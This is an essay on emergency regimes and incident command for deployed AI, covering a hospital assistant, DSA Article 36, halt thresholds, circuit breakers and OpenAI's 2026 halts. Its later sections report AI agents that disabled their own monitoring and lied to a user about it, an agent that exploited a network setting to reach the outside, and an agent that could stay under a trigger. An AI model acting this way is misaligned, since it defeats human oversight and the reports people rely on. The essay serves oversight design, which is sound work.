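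The nearest enacted rule for algorithmic systems is Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it covers the recommendation algorithms of the biggest social networks but not a hospital's AI assistant. Recital 91, in the law's explanatory preamble, describes a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that "can lead to a serious threat" to health or security across the EU or a large part of it. Its examples include wars, terrorism, earthquakes and pandemics.

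The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, recommends action, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. The Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take proportionate measures against any contribution, and report back. The company chooses the measures, which might be changes to content moderation, recommendation algorithms or advertising. The requirement can last up to three months. The European Union's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the chapter that contains Article 36, allows an extension of up to three months and requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments on how it has used the measures.

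Under Article 36, the company has no part in starting the process. This makes sense for a restrictive power, since a company has little reason to request obligations for itself. The article also leaves the choice of measures to the people who understand the system, which avoids some of the trouble Anthropic had in June 2026 with an order it could not carry out as written, but a company may choose the measure that burdens it least. Article 36 also provides no way to relax a limit when an emergency requires more from a system.

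The division of roles came out of a political fight. In April 2022, late in the negotiations, the Commission proposed a crisis mechanism that it could have activated alone. In Access Now's *Civil Society To EU*, digital rights groups warned that the proposal would enable far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach*, the final text stopped the Commission from declaring a crisis by itself and added time limits. The Observatory, a research project on the law, still thinks that vague definitions leave the Commission with a great deal of power. That seems right, since "can lead to a serious threat" describes many ordinary events in world politics.

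The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36. When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Act did not yet fully apply, and the Commission instead issued a non-binding text, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023), on how governments should coordinate their responses to incidents involving illegal content. According to the legal journal eucrim, the Commission and the Board were preparing a protocol for incidents and crises in late November 2025. Article 36 is useful as a drafting model, but nobody yet knows how quickly the Board and the Commission would agree in a real crisis.

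### What a declaration for an AI deployment would state

Neither law sets a trigger for AI emergencies. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. They also found no consensus on which warning signs matter most, and a heavy reliance on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

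*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts possible responses into three classes of severity, from isolating one system to cutting power to critical infrastructure. This helps officials match the response to the size of the incident. But the paper does not cover detection or verification, and it addresses only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas a hospital network would need to act long before that point.

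The Stafford Act avoids part of the problem by basing the decision on whether the event exceeds what the state can do, with no threshold for wind speed or flood depth. A deployer could similarly ask whether its existing controls and permissions are enough to stop the harm, or meet the need, in the time available. People can often answer that without first agreeing on whether anyone has "lost control" of the system.

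A capacity test favours the badly prepared, who run out of options sooner. American politicians are debating the same problem in disaster aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) describes proposals in Congress and from a council appointed by Trump that might give states a larger role. According to Lieb and Wildeman, the council would require states to spend a minimum amount each year to qualify for federal help. A developer or regulator could similarly refuse emergency permissions to a deployer that had never written or rehearsed an emergency plan.

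Under the same test, a deployer can take some emergency measures without a declaration. Illinois could use its own emergency plan without asking Washington, and a hospital network should be able to halt its own assistant without a formal finding. The network needs a declaration to exceed its normal limits or to obtain help that others could otherwise refuse. The table shows what two such declarations might contain, one after the earthquake and one after the network suspects its assistant of causing harm.

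| Element | Earthquake | Suspected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Under normal approvals, staff cannot place patients as fast as they arrive | The assistant has moved patients without approval, and the network's own controls have not stopped it |
| Evidence | Bed counts, ambulance queues, loss of power at one hospital | Transfer records that the assistant cannot edit, and reports from two wards |
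| Scope | Bed planning at six hospitals, excluding drug orders | Every copy of the assistant and every account it uses |
| Powers released | The assistant may reserve beds; emergency clinicians may see allergies and medication | The developer must suspend the service to the network and preserve its logs; its investigators may see the affected records |
| Holder | The network's incident commander, or a named deputy | The incident commander for the halt; a named privacy officer for access to records |
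| Expiry | 12 hours, unless the official who made the declaration renews it on new evidence | 24 hours for access to records; the halt continues until a separate decision to restart |

The finding has to explain why the event calls for the powers. An assistant should be allowed to reserve beds on its own because staff cannot clear the queue, not merely because there has been an earthquake. FEMA's indicators count damage that has already happened. Waiting for damage would be too slow in a fast-moving AI incident, so evidence of an imminent need should also count, as it can before a hurricane. At least one piece of evidence should come from outside the assistant, because a faulty or hostile system may produce false logs.

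A hospital executive's signature alone would not make the second declaration binding on the developer. The network would need a contract in which the developer had agreed to such requests, or an official with legal power to order a shutdown. The network also cannot suspend medical privacy law or invoke crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment when hospitals cannot treat everyone normally, even if its declaration lists those powers.

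The expiry of an AI assistant's emergency permissions should be defined as precisely as the permissions themselves. The Stafford Act is a poor model for this because FEMA can leave an incident period open, as it did in Indiana, where the declaration covered 11 August 2026 "and continuing". Under the separate National Emergencies Act, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but a year is far too long for an assistant that can reserve thousands of beds or open thousands of records in a day. Its extra permissions should last for hours and end automatically unless someone renews them.

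## When the switch should be automatic and when a person should decide

The two declarations for the hospital network assume that an official has time to read the evidence before signing. There may not be time when an agent misbehaves. The network could have software change the regime as soon as an alarm sounds, or it could wait for a person to judge whether the incident is real. The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, how much harm a needless switch would do, and how fast the harm from a real incident would grow.

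### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting

Suppose an alarm suggests that the assistant is doing serious harm and the night manager can halt it. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the harm that a halt would avert, and D the cost of halting needlessly. Carrying on costs pH on average. Halting costs (1 − p)D on average, because the halt is needless with probability 1 − p. Halting is therefore cheaper when

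p > D / (D + H)

If D is $2 million and H is $50 million, the threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8%. A manager who waited until the alarm was more likely right than wrong would act much too late. But if patients depended on the assistant so heavily that a needless halt cost $25 million, the threshold would rise to 33%.

Now add time. Suppose that p is 10% and that any real harm grows by $1 million a minute until it reaches $50 million. Halting at once costs $1.8 million on average, which is 90% of $2 million. The manager could instead call a superior who will know for certain whether the alarm is real. A false alarm then costs nothing, while a real one costs $1 million for every minute of waiting, or $0.1 million a minute on average. The call is worth making only if the answer comes in under 18 minutes. With the same costs, other probabilities give very different limits:

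| Probability that the harm is real | Average cost of halting at once | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | 38 minutes |
| 10% | $1.8 million | 18 minutes |
| 25% | $1.5 million | 6 minutes |
| 50% | $1.0 million | 2 minutes |
| 90% | $0.2 million | 13 seconds |

These limits hold only if the superior makes no mistakes and harm grows steadily. If the superior wrongly dismisses one real incident in ten, the limit at 10% falls from 18 minutes to about 14. If $20 million of the harm comes in the first minute, as it might when strangers can copy patient records, even a one-minute call costs more than halting. If the halt averts only half the harm, the basic threshold nearly doubles, to 7.4%. The money values placed on delayed treatment and lost privacy are also contestable, and a deployer that especially fears rare disasters might halt at a lower probability than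 the formula gives.

The hardest number to obtain is p. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one task in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1% of its alarms are real. That is below the 3.8% threshold, so an automatic halt on every alarm would do more harm than good, despite the monitor's low error rates.

The manager may also be able to pause the assistant while the superior investigates. If a pause costs $50,000 a minute and is easy to reverse, pausing costs $45,000 a minute on average when p is 10%, while letting the assistant run costs $100,000. Software can then start the pause and leave the longer decision to a person. This removes much of the conflict between speed and judgement, but only where a short pause does little harm, which may not be the case in a hospital on the night of an earthquake.

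### Who decides if nobody answers

The superior who must approve the switch may not answer the phone. Researchers have studied this problem as adjustable autonomy, which means varying how much a system decides for itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) criticise earlier designs in which the software either decides alone or hands the decision to a person and waits. Waiting for someone who is out of reach holds up everyone who depends on the decision, but software that decides just to avoid the wait may decide badly.

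One proposal is a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan that sets out who decides first, how long to wait, and who decides next if no answer comes. The plan can also include steps that buy time. For example, an agent might try to make a decision and, if it cannot, tell the others that their shared task will be late and then ask its user. The designers assign penalties to bad decisions, delays and interruptions, and estimate how likely each person is to respond by a given time. They then use a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions under uncertainty, to find the plan with the best expected result.

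The researchers used this method in Electric Elves, a group of software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found presenters and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. An earlier version, which could hand over each decision only once, had failed badly. Over several months, the new version made thousands of decisions about when to involve people, and often transferred control several times when a user did not respond. In separate experiments, the agents made more decisions themselves as the penalty for asking other people rose. They also made more decisions themselves when the penalty for gaining extra time was very low or very high than when it was moderate, so intuition is a poor guide to the best plan.

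Mistakes about lunch do little harm, so Electric Elves is weak evidence for hospitals. Even with such low stakes, users wanted guarantees, and the researchers added safety constraints that let users forbid or require certain actions. The hospital network could write a similar plan for an alarm about unapproved transfers. Software would hold new transfers and call the bed manager. After three minutes without an answer, it would call the duty doctor. After another five, it would halt transfers entirely but leave record summaries running. The assistants in Electric Elves carried out their own plans, but the network should run this one in separate software because the assistant might be the cause of the alarm.

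OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI requires staff to pause a suspicious activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, so pausing is also the default when people cannot decide in time.

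Pausing by default makes sense here, since a needless pause mostly delays research. But OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after the monitoring system detects a concern, so an hour may pass before a pause.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

American stock exchanges introduced automatic halts in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in a day. A market-wide circuit breaker now pauses trading in all American shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Each pause can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. Computers check the index every second, so no official has to decide whether to halt trading.

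The 7% trigger fired four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March it fired one second after the market opened. The exchanges and their regulatory body reviewed the halts with advisers from investment and trading firms. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) says that trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, and that every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, however, still had to stop trading in S&P 500 futures manually. They did so about a minute late, after hearing the news on a conference call, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands in the gap.

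The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway, and the exchanges were judging their own system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes over time between groups (a difference-in-differences method) and finds that the halts increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices just after reopening. It still concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, because they also increased trading and encouraged purchases of the hardest-hit shares.

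Circuit breakers can also change behaviour before they fire. Traders who fear a halt may sell early, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues model this "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and find support for it in market data. China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in 2016. It fired on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it, according to MIT Sloan. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

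The American working group found no magnet effect in March 2020, because prices kept falling after the 7% halts but stopped short of 13%. This is fair evidence that the 13% trigger did not attract prices, but much weaker evidence on whether fear of the first halt had sped up the fall to 7%.

Exchanges have also struggled to choose the right threshold. The 1988 triggers were fixed numbers of points, equal to falls of about 12% and 19% at the time. The exchanges raised them in January 1997, but that October a 4.5% fall stopped trading and a 7.2% fall closed the market for the day. The industry considered this excessive, and the exchanges switched to percentages the next year, starting at 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off a halt, and the exchanges then lowered the first trigger to 7%. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid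 big tech sell-offs* (2026) explains that South Korea starts at 8%, with a 20-minute pause. Its circuit breaker fired on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, for the eighth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

Circuit breakers are easy to automate because they depend on one public number and the usual pause is short. An AI deployer could also automate its switch using things it can count, such as transfers without an approval or new credentials. A fixed limit would become outdated, as the exchanges' fixed points did. If the network set a limit of 200 transfers a night and then doubled in size, ordinary busy nights might trigger the switch. Staff who saw the count approaching the limit might also rush requests through, and an agent with access to the limit could stay just below it.

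Automatic halts for AI agents may also be harder to reverse than trading halts. OpenAI automatically stops some conversations between its models and customers' software when its monitoring detects a possible problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. It also warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A false alarm can therefore end a long task before it finishes, whereas a halt in stock trading usually lasts 15 minutes.

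### The Patriot missile system in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming aircraft and missiles. Its crew can choose an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, or a semi-automatic mode, in which a person authorises each launch. Automatic fire is useful against ballistic missiles, which leave the crew little time to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

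On 23 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and that the crew lacked the communications to get a fuller picture of the airspace around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The crew made the final decision but had little basis for disagreeing with the software.

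The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written about autonomous weapons, recounts that after the radar showed an apparent ballistic missile, a headquarters told a battery to ready its launchers. Nobody ordered a launch, but the crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol had been largely automatic, as heavy missile attacks would require, and called for more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very low error rate could cause deaths. The automatic protocol did not suit this war because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, so p in the formula was low for a doubtful target,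 and D included the lives of friendly crews.

Human approval would have helped only if the approver had enough time and information to refuse. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a similar danger in an electricity grid, where a tired operator accepts an AI assistant's unsafe recommendation because it looks procedurally normal. The review proposes the time from detection to containment as one test of whether a system is fit to deploy. A hospital could also feed its assistant wrong data during drills and count how often doctors reject the resulting transfers.

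### Whether an AI system may change its own regime

So far, a person or separate software has changed the regime, but the AI system could also do it. The hospital assistant might detect that the pharmacy data are out of date before any pharmacist notices, and stop drafting drug orders. A simple rule would let it tighten its own limits but never loosen them.

One reason for this rule is that needless restrictions are easier to reverse than needless relaxations. An assistant that has misread the situation is also likely to misjudge whether it needs more freedom. An attacker who cannot switch off a safeguard might persuade the assistant to do it, and each relaxation could make the next one easier.

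In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents loosened their own oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent, which was repairing software, turned off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. The other, while moving a program, removed a monitor to match a reference version and then falsely told the user that it had not.

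OpenAI said the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, in which the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Knowing the motive would help predict what else such agents might do, but whatever the motive, agents should not have write access to the systems that monitor them. Someone should also check those systems directly, because an agent's own account may be false.

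The first case also shows a weakness in the rule. An instruction to send fewer messages narrows what an agent may do, so an agent could describe turning off alerts as tightening its limits. But turning off alerts makes people less able to notice and stop harm, so it should count as an expansive change. The rule has to forbid an AI system from reducing its own logs, alerts or required approvals, even when the system does less as a result.

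A stronger objection is that needless halts also hurt people. If the hospital assistant handles 2,000 tasks a night and wrongly stops after 1% of them, it will stop 20 times. An attacker could also provoke halts, as the stranger using someone else's display name did when he or she got an agent to shut itself down. Self-restriction is safest when it is narrow and staff have a substitute. For example, the assistant could stop drafting drug orders, alert a pharmacist and continue planning beds. A full halt should normally require a person's decision or a trigger in separate software, unless the hospital has a manual bed-planning system ready to take over.

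The right threshold also changes during a crisis. After the earthquake, a needless halt does more harm because more patients depend on the assistant, so the probability of harm that justifies a halt may be higher than on an ordinary night. But raising the threshold is an expansive change, because it lets the assistant keep running despite stronger signs of trouble. Under the rule, a person has to make that change.

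## Command inside one company

The person who halts an assistant or raises its alarm threshold is usually an employee. On an ordinary day, an employee who is unsure asks a manager, who may ask another. During an incident, under the Incident Command System (ICS), a single commander replaces that chain, chosen for competence regardless of usual rank.

### The first qualified person

Suppose an engineer at the developer notices at 3 a.m. that the hospital assistant is showing patients' records to the wrong hospitals. Under ICS, the first qualified person on the scene takes command, however junior, and keeps it until somebody else formally takes over. A vice-president who joins the call later can ask for command but does not get it automatically. According to FEMA's *IS-0200.c Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, the organisation with primary responsibility for an incident designates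 the commander. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand who is qualified, because otherwise command may go to whoever logs in first.

The commander cannot direct everyone personally. FEMA's guideline is one supervisor for every five people. If 40 engineers join the call, they need eight team leaders, which is too many for one commander, so two more supervisors are needed between the commander and the team leaders. FEMA allows other ratios, and a software team may manage with fewer layers. Engineers may still share information with anyone, such as a suspicious log entry, but an order to change a filter has to come from their own supervisor.

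A fire chief at a burning house needs no special permission, because the job already includes command. A commander needs a written delegation of authority when the incident calls for decisions beyond that person's ordinary job. It usually covers legal limits, spending, priorities and whom to keep informed. Cutting off every customer of an AI model is far beyond an engineer's ordinary job, so a developer should write the delegation before it needs one. For an imaginary developer, it might look like this:

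| Decision | On-call engineer | Incident commander | Chief executive or named deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one customer's agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halt the model for everyone | Only if the commander does not answer within five minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Restart after a halt | No | Only with a safety reviewer's agreement | Only with a safety reviewer's agreement |
| Loosen a safeguard | No | Only changes on a list agreed in advance | Yes, with a written reason |

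The table also protects the engineer, who will hesitate less to halt a service worth millions of dollars an hour if the company has already given them that authority in writing.

### How Google adapted the system for outages

Software companies had the same problem with outages long before they had it with AI agents. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), Google's book on keeping its services running, describes the company's incident system, which is based on ICS. The book illustrates the need for it with an invented outage. The engineer on call is so absorbed in the technical problem that she tells nobody what is happening. Managers keep interrupting her for news, and a colleague tries his own fix, which makes the outage worse.

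Google's remedy was to separate four jobs. The incident commander assigns the work and keeps any job that nobody else has taken. Only the operations team may change the system. One person keeps colleagues and customers informed, and another handles planning, which includes arranging handovers and recording how the system differs from its normal state so that staff can reverse the changes afterwards. An AI company would need the same kind of record to restore an assistant's routine settings after a crisis.

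Google also told its staff to declare an incident if they needed a second team's help, if customers could see the problem, or if an hour of concentrated work had not solved it. An engineer can apply these tests without predicting how serious the incident will become.

Rank also causes problems in software companies. PagerDuty, whose products alert engineers to outages, publishes training material that gives the incident commander authority over everyone on the call, whatever their usual positions. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks whether the executive wants to take command. An executive who agrees becomes responsible for the response; otherwise, the executive must stop giving orders. Executives can still overrule the commander, but they can't do so without everyone on the call knowing.

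The comparison with outages has a limit. During an outage, everybody wants the service restored, because that ends the harm. A misbehaving AI system is usually still running, and most of its users may be pleased with it. The incident commander may have to cause an outage, on disputed evidence, against the wishes of colleagues who think nothing is wrong. An hour of concentrated work would also be far too long to wait if an agent were copying patient records.

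### Who decides at the leading AI companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sets out who decides what about dangerous capabilities. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. When OpenAI set up the committee, The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter would chair it and that it could delay a model's release until safety concerns had been dealt with.

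This arrangement suits a planned release, when an advisory group has time to meet, but is less helpful in an emergency that requires an immediate decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, is more relevant to a model already in service. Under the framework, OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then follow an incident response plan to judge its severity and decide whom to notify, and response teams contain it.

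The plan may well name a commander, but the framework does not, so an outsider cannot find out who may switch off the model. The framework makes two legal entities responsible for compliance, one in the United States and one in Ireland. It also lists by title the people who may propose changes to it, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer.

The framework contains a partial trigger. When OpenAI accepts the risk of a model, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. A commander could use those conditions to decide when to restrict the model. But if the reasons no longer hold, the framework specifies a new assessment and an updated report for models covered by European law.

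OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the process from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and again before the public can use it. The most detailed account of who decides comes from a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞. According to its article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, under the board committee's oversight. The word "may" leaves open who decides when the group does not check.

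A framework can also name a role that is hard to find in practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a Head of Preparedness, but the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A company that reorganises often would benefit from the ICS rule that an empty post's duties pass to the next level up.

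Anthropic's arrangements were more specific about deployed models, at least in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since revised. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, jointly made the main decisions about safeguards. If a deployed model needed stronger protection than Anthropic could provide, even as a stopgap, the company committed to replacing it with a less capable one. The policy also called for emergency procedures and exercises, including for emergencies that might require restricting access to a deployed model. It did not name who on duty would act before either officer was available.

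Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a corporate body such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. A council can weigh evidence that no single engineer understands, but someone has to run the response until the council meets.

Laws and standards are no more complete. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume.

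### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's decisions show more about its practice than the frameworks do. Between July and November 2026, it disclosed a series of halts and delays, most of them to its own research:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it required before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face breach | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | A separate check of each piece of work |
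| From 7 August | Internal work with its Astra model that fell short of new security requirements | Stricter isolation, monitoring and access controls |
| By mid-August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| August | Its largest planned run of such training | More evidence from smaller runs that the model behaves as intended |
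| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An investigation and repair of a gap in network security |
| September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting the company's safety standards |

OpenAI imposed the August restrictions because tests over a few days had left it unable to rule out that Astra could attack well-defended systems without human help, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced the restrictions the next day. The *Preparedness Framework* calls this ability a Critical capability and requires safeguards for it during development, even if the company has no plan to release the model. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

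The written rule worked well here. Staff could restrict Astra without proving it was dangerous if they could not show that it fell below the threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue. OpenAI then resumed work piece by piece and gave safety and alignment research priority for moving to the new secure environments.

Neither August announcement names the person who gave the orders. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, but her explanation doesn't show that she had the authority to shelve the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the company's view that stronger evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to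 proceed.

The September halt is the most useful case for command because the timing was reported. A research agent working on a search task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours after that. Human review therefore took up about nine-tenths of the time between the agent's first message and the halt.

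OpenAI's rule from August expects staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes unless they have established that the alarm is false. The rule covers only the most serious alerts, and it is unclear whether this alert was one of them. If it was, staff overran the limit by two hours. Either way, a faster off switch would have made little difference, but a commander with clear orders to pause first might have prevented most of the delay.

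OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop. If a research model reaches the internet, software now also pauses the work automatically and alerts security staff.

The first qualified person can take command of an incident only after somebody notices that something is wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do.

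Nearly all these halts also affected work inside the company. Pausing research slows OpenAI down and costs it money, but it does not leave a hospital without a bed planner. Delaying a release takes nothing away from existing users. The cases are good evidence that a company will restrict its own research at some expense, and weaker evidence that it would halt a popular service.

### Many people to stop a system, few to restart it

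A company can speed up a halt by letting more employees order one. Suppose each employee who could halt the assistant has a 20% chance of noticing a real problem and acting on it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 67% with five such employees and 99% with twenty.

People who are allowed to halt a model may not do it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Any of them could have stopped the escalator, but it was nobody's job. A company that lets two hundred engineers halt a model should still assign one of them, by name, to watch it on each shift.

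Letting more employees halt the system also leads to more needless halts. If each employee orders one once in a thousand nights, twenty employees will cause at least one on about 2% of nights, and two hundred on about 18%. That may be tolerable for a research system but probably not for a hospital on which patients depend, so there the wider group should be able to halt only single tasks or tools, and only the commander should be able to order a full halt.

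Letting any one person act alone is riskier for restarts than for halts. Suppose ten people can each restart the system alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes that mistake is 65%. If two named people must agree, the chance falls to 1%. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide for everyone, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call "the unilateralist's curse". It also affects halts, where the most pessimistic member decides, but a needless halt is usually easier to correct than a mistaken restart.

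Two reviewers will often read the same logs and share the same blind spot, so the true risk is well above 1%. A second reviewer helps most when they have different evidence or a different boss. Before approving a restart, reviewers also need documentation to assess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration for now.

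Letting only a few people restart an assistant is harder to justify when a halt itself does harm. If the only two people who can restart the hospital's assistant are asleep, patients wait. Each of them needs a deputy, and staff need a way to restore harmless functions, such as record summaries, while the rest stay off. Control Room stops the output of frontier research models if Control Room itself fails. That is a cautious choice for research, but in a hospital the same design would shut down the service whenever the off switch had a fault.

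### Pressure on an internal commander

An incident commander inside a company works for people who lose money during a halt. In OpenAI's framework, the leadership that can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice also runs the business. According to Fortune (2025), the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. A commander who wants to keep a model offline will therefore know that others in the company could cite a competitor's release as a reason to bring it back.

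The expense and delay of caution are also easier to measure than the benefits. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said that meeting the new security standards had brought great cost and delay. An executive can see both in a budget, but not a second breach that the safeguards prevented.

In 2026, OpenAI stopped training on its most capable models twice in about two months and held back a finished model, which suggests that a company will sometimes halt work despite commercial pressure. But these are only the pauses it chose to disclose. Outsiders cannot count the alarms that staff dismissed or the halts that executives refused, so they cannot tell how often commercial pressure prevailed. The halts also followed a highly public breach, when regulators and customers were paying close attention and continuing as before would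 also have hurt the company.

A company can take some of the pressure off the commander by delegating the power to halt in writing beforehand, since using an existing power is easier than asking for a new one in the middle of the night. An executive who wants to resume early must take responsibility by name when asked PagerDuty's question. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for disclosure, in which any employee can propose making an incident public and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. That group also answers to the leadership, so the arrangement protects employees from an obstructive manager better than it protects the public from a determined chief executive. Stronger protection would require someone outside the company to see both the alarms and the decisions.

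### Whether incident command works

Researchers have mostly studied how people use ICS and have not shown that it saves lives or property, which weakens the case for copying it. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, interviewed and observed members of a large Californian fire department. They found that the system owed its reliability to flexibility within a formal structure. Commanders added and removed roles as a fire changed, people switched jobs, and authority moved to whoever had the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Firefighters could also improvise within limits that everyone understood.

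That supports letting a night engineer command a vice-president. But the study covered a single department, in the field ICS was designed for, whose members had trained with it for years. It had no comparison group, so it can explain how ICS might produce good results, but it can't show that another system would have done worse.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) drew on the work of urban search and rescue teams in nine disasters. They concluded that the Incident Command System (ICS) works best when its users already belong to a community, face familiar demands, and do not have to absorb many improvised groups and volunteers. It works less well in a large disaster, where those conditions do not hold. Because the cases came from search and rescue, the findings may not apply to slower work such as restoring services. The researchers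 also could not assign ICS to some disasters and withhold it from others.

Moynihan (2009), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, compared several American emergencies, including Hurricane Katrina. He found that organisations shared and contested authority despite a formal hierarchy, and that commanders depended heavily on trust between people who had worked together before. Case studies like these are good at finding reasons for failure but poor at measuring how much the command structure mattered, because the worst disasters also strain every other part of a response. A later review by Jensen and Thompson (2016) found little research and continuing disagreement about how well the Incident Command System works.

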